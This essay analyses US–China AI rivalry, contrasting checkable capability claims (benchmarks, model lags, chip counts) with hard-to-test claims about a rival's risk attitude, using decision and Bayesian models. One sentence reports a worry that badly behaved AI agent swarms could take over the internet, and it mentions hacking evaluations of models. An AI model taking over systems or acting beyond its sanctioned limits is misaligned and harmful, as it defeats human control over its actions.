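# Why claims that a rival is reckless with AI are harder to disprove than claims about its capabilities

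## Claims about what a rival can do and claims about what it will risk

Governments decide how fast to develop a dangerous technology partly by judging their rivals. In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the rival is nearly always China, and people make two kinds of claim about it. A *capability claim* is about what a rival has or can do, such as how many advanced chips its companies own or how well their models perform. An *attitude claim* is about how much danger a rival will accept. A common example is "they will never slow down." Analysts can usually check a capability claim within months or years, but an attitude claim can stay unsettled for decades. American politicians and executives nevertheless use both kinds of claim to justify policy, often in the same sentence.

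People made many such claims in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading American AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. On September 13 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and he called that a threat to every American. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, he objected to haste and wanted Congress to handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies.

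In the interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a reporter asked Amodei whether the United States should slow down if China would not, and he called this "the toughest dilemma".

### Taking the statements apart

Johnson's warning contains at least four claims, most of them unspoken:

1. A hasty law would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers are close enough to overtake them if that happens.
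3. China would press on instead of slowing down as well.
4. A China in the lead would harm Americans.

Claim 2, the capability claim, is less definite than it sounds. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Until someone answers, no measurement could show that the United States has lost. Once those terms are set, checking the claim is routine. For example, Anthropic claims in a document on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a stake in the answer, but outsiders can estimate chip numbers independently.

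Claim 3 is the one that usually depends on an attitude claim. Much of the argument depends on Claim 3, because if Beijing would slow down too, the United States would lose little of its lead by showing restraint.

Amodei's dilemma also depends on whether a rival would hold back, which he leaves as an open question. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, he warns in his essay that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back in the belief that China would too, and China then did not. He therefore demands strict verification. He worries about China's attitude without claiming to know it. He told CBS News that he doubted a common speed limit was possible because pulling ahead brings such a large military advantage, though he thought governments should try. That incentive affects every state in the race, including the United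 States.

Amodei makes firmer claims about China elsewhere in the essay. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him on the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead. His sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason against a pause. These claims are about how Beijing would use power, so they could be true even if Chinese leaders were extremely careful.

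Claims about what China is willing to risk also matter less to American policy the further China lags in capability. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei supposed that the United States was two years ahead and could spend perhaps six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use the technology to dominate them.

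David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that the United States could neither trust nor verify any Chinese promise, as reported in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also reports the rejection, and includes an explanation from Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, that Beijing regards the proposal as an American bid for technological dominance. A refusal on those grounds is evidence of Chinese suspicion, but gives little evidence of how much danger China would accept. If Sacks is right about verification, Washington could not tell whether China was keeping its word or cheating, so confidence that it would cheat must rest on something other than its observed compliance.

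Reassuring claims deserve the same treatment. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), a conversation between two NPR journalists, separates whether China can build the most advanced models first from whether it wants to. Feng adds that building a model able to destroy humanity is arguably not in China's interest. This is also a claim about attitude, based on an argument from interest. The same argument would imply that no American AI company is reckless, and Coxon resigned because he disagreed with that conclusion.

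### What "reckless" can mean

An *intention* is what an actor means to do with its capabilities, and observers sometimes have direct evidence of one. Kelly and Feng point to Chinese planning documents that set out a wish to develop AI and apply it as fast as possible. Observers can only guess at other intentions. The Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Beijing would be glad if fear led the United States to slow down. She may be right, but a cautious China would welcome that as much as a reckless one would.

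*Risk attitude* is narrower: how an actor weighs a possible catastrophe against a possible gain. It is distinct from how likely the actor thinks the catastrophe is. A simple model keeps the two apart. Suppose an actor believes that going ahead will end in catastrophe with probability p. It values the prize at G and the loss at L, and counts staying put as zero. Going ahead then looks worthwhile when

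(1 − p) × G > p × L,

which is the same as p < G / (G + L). The belief is p. The risk attitude is the threshold on the right, the highest chance of catastrophe the actor will tolerate. If the loss weighs fifty times as much as the prize, the actor stops once p exceeds about 2%. If it weighs only twice as much, the actor carries on until p reaches 33%. (Both figures are illustrative, and the model ignores what the rival does in the meantime.)

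People call an actor reckless for three different reasons, each corresponding to a different term of the inequality. An *unconvinced* actor thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so its p is small. An *indifferent* actor sees the danger but cares little about the harm, perhaps because other people would bear it, so its L is small. A *gambler* sees the danger and cares about the harm, but wants the prize enough to accept the risk, so its G is very large. Strictly speaking, recklessness means knowingly accepting a large risk of catastrophe for a gain. The indifferent actor and the gambler are therefore reckless, while the unconvinced actor is not, though it may be badly mistaken. American criminal law draws a similar distinction. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial risk, while a negligent one fails to notice it.

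In everyday usage, calling something "reckless" doesn't have to be a claim about what anyone believes. When Amodei writes that building AI too fast "is reckless", he is judging the pace, which can be too fast even if the builder believes it is safe.

Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, think AI systems are still a long way from improving themselves beyond human control. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They do regulate dangers they believe in, and most new public-facing models must be registered and undergo a series of tests before release. On this reading, China's leaders doubt the danger of losing control rather than knowingly accept it. But this is Chan's interpretation, and a government that had decided to take the risk would have good reason to claim to believe the same thing.

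An analyst in Beijing could easily build a case that the United States is reckless too. Trump dismissed the September warnings as a "sick conspiracy", which, taken at face value, means he is unconvinced of the danger. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. He was joking, but he accepted the danger and chose the relative advantage, which is roughly how a gambler reasons. Wang told CBS News that the American government does think AI is risky but puts technological competition first when it looks at China.

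Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Evidence of danger may change the mind of an unconvinced government, but it would not sway a gambler, who has already taken the danger into account. A gambler might respond to a smaller prize, for instance an assurance that no rival will seize it. Someone who mistakes an unconvinced Chinese government for a reckless one therefore gives up on persuasion in the one case where it could work. A government's conduct seldom shows which diagnosis is right, because all three kinds of actor may race.

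### Inflated threats and honest mistakes

A false statement about a rival need not be a lie. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, separates three things that writers on the subject often run together:

- *Misperception*: a speaker misjudges a threat and therefore presents it out of proportion.
- *Threat emphasis*: a speaker sincerely believes the threat is massive and appeals to fear so that people will act. The speaker may be right.
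- *Threat inflation*: a speaker knowingly exaggerates the threat in order to persuade.

Rosenberg concedes that emphasis and inflation are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended, and the paper's own examples show this. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, came close to confessing to inflation, but only later, when he acknowledged that selling the public on the communist threat in the late 1940s had sometimes called for rhetoric "clearer than truth". Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary under George W. Bush, told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". The memo proves that he wanted to persuade people, but not that he thought the threat smaller than he said, since he could have written it sincerely.

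On Rosenberg's definition, a charge of threat inflation is a claim about somebody's mind, so a critic who accuses Johnson or Amodei of inflating the Chinese threat faces much the same difficulty as a politician who accuses Beijing of recklessness. A looser definition, presenting a threat as larger than the evidence supports in order to persuade, is easier to apply. Outsiders can compare a statement with the evidence, and there is rarely any doubt that a politician arguing for a policy on television aims to persuade. This definition doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere, and neither does the definition of *interested advocacy*, which is argument by someone who gains money, office or a policy they want if others believe the claim.

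### Why refutation is too strict a test

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. Counting white swans can never prove a universal statement such as "all swans are white", but one black swan refutes it.

The claim "They will never slow down" is falsifiable in Popper's sense, at least in principle, because a single Chinese slowdown would refute it. Other claims about a rival's attitude to risk, such as "there is some prize for which Beijing would risk catastrophe", can't be falsified even in principle. However many gambles Beijing declines, a larger prize might still tempt it.

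Even falsifiable claims are rarely strictly refuted in practice, because nobody tests a claim alone. As the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out before Popper, a prediction follows from a claim together with background assumptions, so when the prediction fails, a defender can give up one of the assumptions instead of the claim. If a Chinese model does badly on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), someone convinced of Chinese strength can reply that the developer is holding back its best model. If China slows down, someone convinced of Chinese recklessness can reply that it ran out of chips, or that it is pretending to be cautious until the Americans relax.

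Both kinds of claim can be defended against contrary evidence, but the defense of a capability claim is easier to test. If a developer has held back a better model, that model should appear at some point, and the excuse becomes less believable if two years pass without it. Saying that Beijing's apparent caution is only a show replaces one claim about its intentions with another that is no easier to check.

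### How far one observation moves a belief

A more useful question than "does this refute the claim?" is how strongly an observation favours the claim over its denial. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

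odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The further an observation's likelihood ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the observation should shift belief. If the ratio is near 1, the observation barely tests the claim, however impressive it sounds.

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst starts at 50% on the capability claim that a Chinese developer has matched a certain American model. A strong benchmark result has probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Because the result is nine times as likely if the claim is true, seeing it once raises the analyst's estimate to 90%.

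An analyst starts at even odds on whether a state is cautious or reckless, and then the state's leader makes a speech about AI safety. A cautious state makes such a speech with probability 0.95. A reckless state makes it with probability 0.8, because the speech requires no sacrifice and pleases foreigners. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19, so the analyst's probability that the state is cautious rises from 50% to 54%.

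| Observation | Claim under test | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong benchmark result | The developer has caught up | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Safety speech | The state is cautious | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| No safety speech | The state is cautious | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Refusal to slow down | The state is reckless | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |

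The last row applies the same standard to alarming evidence. It assumes that even a cautious state would often refuse an American proposal to slow down, because it thought the danger remote or distrusted the United States. If so, the refusal that Sacks cited is about as uninformative as the speeches that reassure his opponents. Silence, in the third row, would be real evidence, but Beijing has spoken publicly about the risks. According to CBS News, Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" of the technology and said a month later that countries must keep AI under human control.

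Repeated official speeches add little evidence because they are not independent. A government that has decided to present itself as careful will do so again next month, whatever its real attitude. If the speeches were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and thirteen speeches with a ratio of 1.19 each would be about as informative as one benchmark result with a ratio of 9. But suppose that after the first speech, a cautious state repeats the message each time with probability 0.99 and a reckless one with probability 0.98. Then all thirteen speeches together raise the analyst's confidence that the state is cautious to only about 57%.

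Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because either kind of actor could make them while giving up almost nothing. A *costly signal* is an act whose burdens a cautious actor would accept and a reckless one would not. If cautious states took such a step 30% of the time and reckless states 3% of the time, the ratio would be 10, and a single instance would be stronger evidence than all thirteen speeches, even if the speeches were independent.

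Weak evidence also explains how honest people can disagree about a rival for so long. If one analyst initially thinks a claim is 10% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely, the benchmark result moves them to 50% and 99%. If the claim is that a state is cautious and the evidence is one safety speech, they move only to 12% and 91%, and neither has reasoned badly. A misperception can therefore last a long time even if nobody exaggerates.

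All of this depends on the probabilities used, which are also easier to estimate for capability claims. Analysts have seen many models tested on many benchmarks and have some idea how often a weak model scores well. Nobody has a comparable record of reckless states and their speeches. An analyst who thinks a reckless state would be just as likely as a cautious one to make the speech gets a ratio of exactly 1 and learns nothing from it, and no data set exists that could correct that estimate. The two sides can therefore agree on what Xi said and still disagree about what it is evidence for.

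### A difference of degree and delay

Claims about a rival's attitude to risk can still be tested, but the tests are harder and come later. Developers release new models all the time, so evidence about capability keeps arriving. A government rarely faces a clear choice about whether to risk catastrophe for a large gain, and when it does, outsiders may not see the deliberations until someone opens the archives.

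Dates also make a claim easier to test. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as some of those seen over the summer could be capable of taking over the entire internet. By late 2027, readers will be much better able to judge that claim about machines. "They will never slow down" and "they would never take such a risk" have no deadline, so their defenders can wait indefinitely.

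The two kinds of claim overlap in how easily they can be checked. A country can hide a capability for years in a secret weapons programme, and nobody can check a claim that a country will "lose the race" until someone defines the race. But someone who predicts that Beijing will refuse a specific inspection by a specific month has turned part of a claim about attitude into one that can be proved wrong by then.

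## How claims about Chinese AI capability get checked

A claim that China is overtaking the United States in AI needs a metric as well as a date, as the results for one Chinese model in July 2026 show. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within hours. It came third on a broader index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A week later, British and American government testers reported that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. All three results can be right, because the tests measure different things. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth on the broader index by mid-September. David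 Sacks had already used the July results to argue that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

### Downloading the model

Outsiders can check Chinese models mainly because Chinese companies publish the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are *open-weight* in this sense, while the leading American ones are closed.

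American testers don't need a Chinese company's cooperation to check a model they can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tested a model by the Beijing company Z.ai for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure a faulty installation wasn't hurting the model's performance.

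Small choices in testing still affect the results. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of those tests. Few people can repeat tests of the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

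### Two months behind, or eight?

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model and published test results in which V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out roughly two months earlier. On May 1 CAISI (2026) published its own evaluation, which put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older.

CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that

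probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260 ± 28. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

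The ± 28 is a 95% confidence interval. If GPT-5 was level with V4 Pro, American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or more than 50 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress, which is too little to explain a six-month disagreement. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

| Test | Availability | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
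|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Restricted | 63% | 46% |

One possible explanation is *contamination*, which means that a model has seen a test's questions, or close copies of them, during training. That would fit V4 Pro's poor results on the two tests that developers can't freely download. Another is selection: DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited its model. The hacking test supports this second explanation, because it is public but DeepSeek left it out of its report, and V4 Pro trails there too. (CAISI estimated that 32% from a subset of the tasks.)

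CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen tests that favour American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. Outsiders can't settle the matter by rerunning PortBench, which is kept private so that developers can't train on it.

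A second government, the UK's, tested V4 Pro that summer. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months before it. On a longer simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older. These results cover only hacking, so they can't confirm CAISI's overall figure, but they also put the lag well above two months. Within about three months of DeepSeek's announcement, outsiders had good reason to doubt the most flattering figure, though they hadn't agreed on a replacement.

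The same thing happened with GLM-5.2 in June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. One public coding test roughly supports this, with GLM-5.2 scoring within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8. But on CAISI's private PortBench, it scored 41.7 ± 4.5 against 60.7 ± 4.0 for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI placed it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

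### Hacking tests

The richest independent evidence is on hacking ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on the short tasks and just under seven months older on the simulation. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025.

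AISI trusts the simulation result less, because it has few such simulations and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers based Kimi K3's overall hacking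 score on those 41 tasks alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models.

The lag hasn't shrunk further in newer results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, finds that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 performs as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

### How scores become months

To estimate a Chinese model's lag, analysts have to find the date when American models performed as well as it does now. There is rarely an exact match because developers release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to handle this: compare with the nearest weaker American model, compare with the nearest stronger one, or, as scaling01 prefers, fit smooth lines through both countries' scores.

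Estimates of how far Chinese models lag depend heavily on which American model they are compared with. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. A straight line between those two American models puts the lag at just under seven months. The estimate can therefore vary by more than three months even when everyone accepts the scores. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

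Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch's newer estimate for 2026 is four months, but it measures the gap between open and closed models, which approximates the gap between China and the United States only because the leading open models are mostly Chinese.

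| Source | Comparison | Lag in months | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) | Ends in late 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 | Not a comparison of countries |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 | Some tests are private |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 | Some tests are private |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 | Hacking only |
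| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 | Hacking only |

All of these estimates use public release dates. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months and very likely have much better models in-house. If so, the gap between the two countries' best internal models is larger than the table shows, but the size of that extra lead is a capability claim that outsiders can't check.

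### Why a gap of 3% can also be a gap of months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported a similar gap of 3%, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also carried the estimate in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are consistent with a lag of several months, because they measure the difference between two scores rather than the time the second country takes to reach the first one's score.

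A percentage also depends heavily on the test. In Bloomberg's comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model scored 3% lower, but it also lost 14% more points. A test is *saturated* when both models score close to full marks, and it can then hardly separate them. GLM-5.2 and the American models all scored at least 95% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those tests provide almost no evidence about who is ahead.

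Test designers respond by writing harder questions, and the gap can reopen without any model changing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different periods on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its time. On September 1 the best open model trailed the leader on Artificial Analysis's index by three points. By late November Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American models had improved sharply in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. The change in the gap therefore doesn't measure model progress alone.

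### Putting a date on overtaking

After AISI's results came out, a technology executive told NDTV that the lag had fallen from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". That prediction can't be disproved because it has no date.

Figures from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, make a more precise version possible. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long the tasks they complete half the time would take a human. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held from September 1, 2026, open models would catch up in about 11 to 15 months, in the second half of 2027. The range depends on which group's rate is used to convert the lag into doublings.

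This version can be tested, but it isn't necessarily a good forecast. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy. Small errors in either doubling time would move the date by months or leave no date at all, because open and closed models would never meet if they improved equally fast.

By late November Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might instead grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American companies were making their models harder to copy. That figure is also a projection. The article supports it with Epoch's six-to-seven-month estimate for GLM-5.3. Epoch measured hacking, but the article broadens the result by describing it as a gap in intelligence.

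### Counting chips

Model tests show what Chinese developers have already built. Chips affect what they can build next, and analysts have three main ways of counting chips, each of which misses a lot.

Customs records show only declared imports, so they miss smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centers elsewhere in Asia rent computing capacity to Chinese customers, a practice the Commerce Department has recently restricted.

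Factory estimates start from silicon wafers, which manufacturers cut into pieces called dies:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip.

The yield is the share of dies that work, and manufacturers rarely reveal it. In an invented example, a factory processes 20,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and each chip needs two dies. A yield of 30% gives 180,000 chips and a yield of 50% gives 300,000, so different assumptions about yield alone can account for a large disagreement between estimates of chip output.

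Official testimony may draw on intelligence that outsiders lack, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend model in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum. The two figures may not be comparable, because Kessler was talking about production capacity and Huawei could also draw on a stockpile. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had reported in March that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei.

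Even an exact count of chips wouldn't measure computing power, because chips differ in speed. Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, according to specifications from Tom's Hardware.

A dispute over DeepSeek's chips has lasted longer. In December 2024 the company reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The following month Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because the United States had banned their export to China. A week later the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s and most of the rest were weaker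 versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China.

Wang's total therefore gained some support, while his accusation became much smaller. DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 doesn't refute either estimate, because it covers only the chips used to train one model, and a company can own many more. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, and Nvidia replied that its review indicated lawfully acquired H800s. That September DeepSeek acknowledged owning some older A100s as well. No outside inspector has published a count of DeepSeek's hardware, so the number of banned chips remains contested, even though they could in principle be counted.

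### Claims that outsiders can hardly check

Contamination and saturation are easier problems, because testers can write new questions and keep them private. They can do much less about a model they can't obtain. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights because hackers might misuse it. Until a developer publishes the weights, testers have to use its servers and can't be sure which version of the model they are testing or what safeguards are in place. If the developer offers no access at all, they can only rely on what it says about the model. Chinese companies could end most independent testing by keeping their best models closed. Alibaba has already kept Qwen 4 closed, and customers can use it only through the company's servers.

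A company usually has to release a secret model to make money from it, but it can profit from hidden chips while concealing them. Analysts can still estimate an upper limit on the number of hidden chips, because large data centers use a lot of electricity and factories can make only so many chips. They can therefore reject a claim that China secretly has ten times the known supply of chips more confidently than a claim that one company has 10,000 smuggled ones.

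Military systems are the most opaque. A government doesn't publish the weights of a targeting system, and it has reason to exaggerate the system's performance to deter enemies or hide it to surprise them. Public hacking tests are a poor substitute for examining these systems directly. One such test, "The Last Ones," has no defenders fighting back and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded network. Claims that Iraq was hiding weapons were similarly hard to refute from outside before the 2003 invasion.

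A claim that China has a decisive secret military AI is nearly as hard to check as a claim that its leaders are reckless, because in both cases a believer can explain the absence of evidence as successful concealment. But inspectors who gained access to the AI could test it, while a leader's files would show only what that leader had said and decided so far.

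## Why racing does not reveal a rival's attitude to risk

People's decisions are usually better evidence than their speeches of how much risk they will accept. But a government that speeds up AI development despite hearing the warnings might be willing to gamble, might doubt the warnings, or might dread losing to a rival that won't slow down. The decision Americans most often hold against China is its choice to keep developing AI quickly, and they reason that it must therefore be willing to gamble.

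The argument that racing can't settle the matter has five steps:

1. How fast an actor develops AI depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much it values the possible outcomes, and what it expects its rivals to do.
2. Many combinations of these lead to fast development.
3. Only some of the combinations amount to recklessness.
4. An observation that fits the reckless combinations and the others equally well can't tell them apart.
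5. Fast development alone therefore can't establish that an actor is reckless.

Step 1 may be too simple, since a company can build quickly out of habit or because its investors expect it to. But these additional explanations for speed strengthen the conclusion.

Racing can still be some evidence of recklessness under Step 4. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be reckless, unconvinced of the danger, afraid of losing, or cautious enough to stop. Seeing the rival race rules out the cautious type, so the probability of recklessness rises from 25% to 33%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Further months of the same racing don't change this probability, because all three remaining types would keep racing.

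Calling a rival's behavior "racing" can also assume what that behavior is supposed to prove. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says an actor is racing if its AI decisions are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up to reach AGI before others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) By that definition, fast development alone doesn't show that a company is racing, because it may be building fast to win customers. For the five steps, "racing" need only mean developing AI fast when going slower was possible.

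### Three actors that all race

The simple model of risk attitude in the first section left out the rival. With the rival included, an actor races if

(1 − p) × G − p × L > −q × D.

As before, p is the estimated chance of catastrophe, G the gain and L the loss. q is the chance that the rival wins if the actor pauses, and D is the harm the actor would suffer if the rival won, which can include the risk that the rival's own AI causes a catastrophe. The left side is what the actor expects from racing, and the right side is what it expects from pausing.

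In this invented example, G is 10, D is 20 and q is 0.9, so pausing is worth −18 to every actor.

| Actor | p | L | Value of racing | At present | If the rival credibly pauses | If persuaded that p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10% | 50 | 4 | Races | Races | Races |
| Unconvinced | 0.5% | 1,000 | 4.95 | Races | Races | Stops |
| Fearful | 5% | 400 | −10.5 | Races | Stops | Stops |

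The fearful actor expects to lose by racing, but to lose more by pausing. If the rival credibly pauses, q falls to zero, and the fearful actor stops racing because it loses nothing by pausing. It stops even if it isn't certain the rival will pause, as long as q is below about 53%. The other two keep racing because they expect to gain from it whatever the rival does.

If all three are instead persuaded that p is 10%, racing is worth −91 to the unconvinced actor and −31 to the fearful one. Stopping is worth −18, so both stop. The reckless actor already believed that p was 10% and keeps racing. An observer could therefore tell the three apart by how they respond to a credible pause and to successful persuasion, but not by watching them race.

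Neither test is easy to run. One works only if the rival believes in the pause, and the other only if outsiders know that the persuasion worked. An actor that keeps racing after a frightening incident may be reckless, or the incident may not have changed its estimate of the danger. The results also depend on the numbers. If D were 40, the fearful actor would keep racing even at p = 10%, because −31 is better than −36, and the persuasion test would make it look reckless.

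The fearful actor knowingly accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe, but it does so to avoid a loss. Recklessness in the strict sense means accepting the risk for a gain. Some people would still call this actor reckless, but even they should expect it to stop when its rival does, contrary to the claim that "they will never slow down."

### What choices reveal about beliefs

Decision theorists have met the same difficulty in a much simpler setting. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage set out conditions under which a person's choices among bets seem to reveal both how likely they think each event is and how much they value each prize. If someone prefers a bet that pays $1,000 if it rains tomorrow to one that pays $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads, they presumably think rain is more than 50% likely.

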